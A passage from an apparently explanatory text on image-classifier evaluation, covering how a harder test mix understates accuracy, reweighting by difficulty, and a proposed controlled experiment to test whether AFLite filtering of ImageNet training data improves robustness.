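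It also shows how easily a harder test can make a model look worse than it is. The convolutional network trained on half-hard CIFAR-10 data scored 69.1% on a test with the same mix, an apparent drop of eight points from 77.1%. But it scored 76.7% on ordinary pictures, so it had hardly become worse. To avoid this confusion, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measure accuracy at each level of difficulty and reweight the results to match the original mix, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with votes on ImageNetV2. For the half-hard network, this method estimated 76.4% on ordinary pictures, close to the measured 76.7%.

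The calculation works only if the filter keeps a random sample of the pictures at each level. AFLite removes the most predictable pictures, so accuracy on them can't be estimated from the filtered test.

### An experiment that would isolate the benefit of filtering

A better experiment would start with one pool of ImageNet training images and compare networks trained on five sets:

1. the images AFLite keeps;
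2. a random subset of exactly the same size;
3. a random subset with the same number of images from each class as the filtered set;
4. the filtered set with its wrong labels corrected;
5. the whole pool.

Comparing the second and third sets would measure the effect of the class mix. Comparing the first and third would show whether AFLite's choice of images within each class helps. Correcting the filtered set's labels would show how much label errors hurt training on it, although the third set would need the same correction for a fair comparison.

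All the networks should train for the same number of steps, and the researchers should repeat each run several times with new random subsets and new starting weights. If scores on ImageNet-A vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs of each kind would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between the average scores. A true gain of 1.9 points would then be about three standard errors. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with subsets of several sizes, since training on hard examples may hurt when the subset is 40% of ImageNet and help when it is 80%.

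The tests should include the ordinary validation images and shifted sets not used in the filtering, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Networks trained on random subsets of different sizes would provide the baseline for effective robustness. A network trained on filtered images would have to score above that baseline to show that the filter had selected more useful images. To justify discarding data a practitioner already has, the network would also have to outperform one trained on the whole pool.
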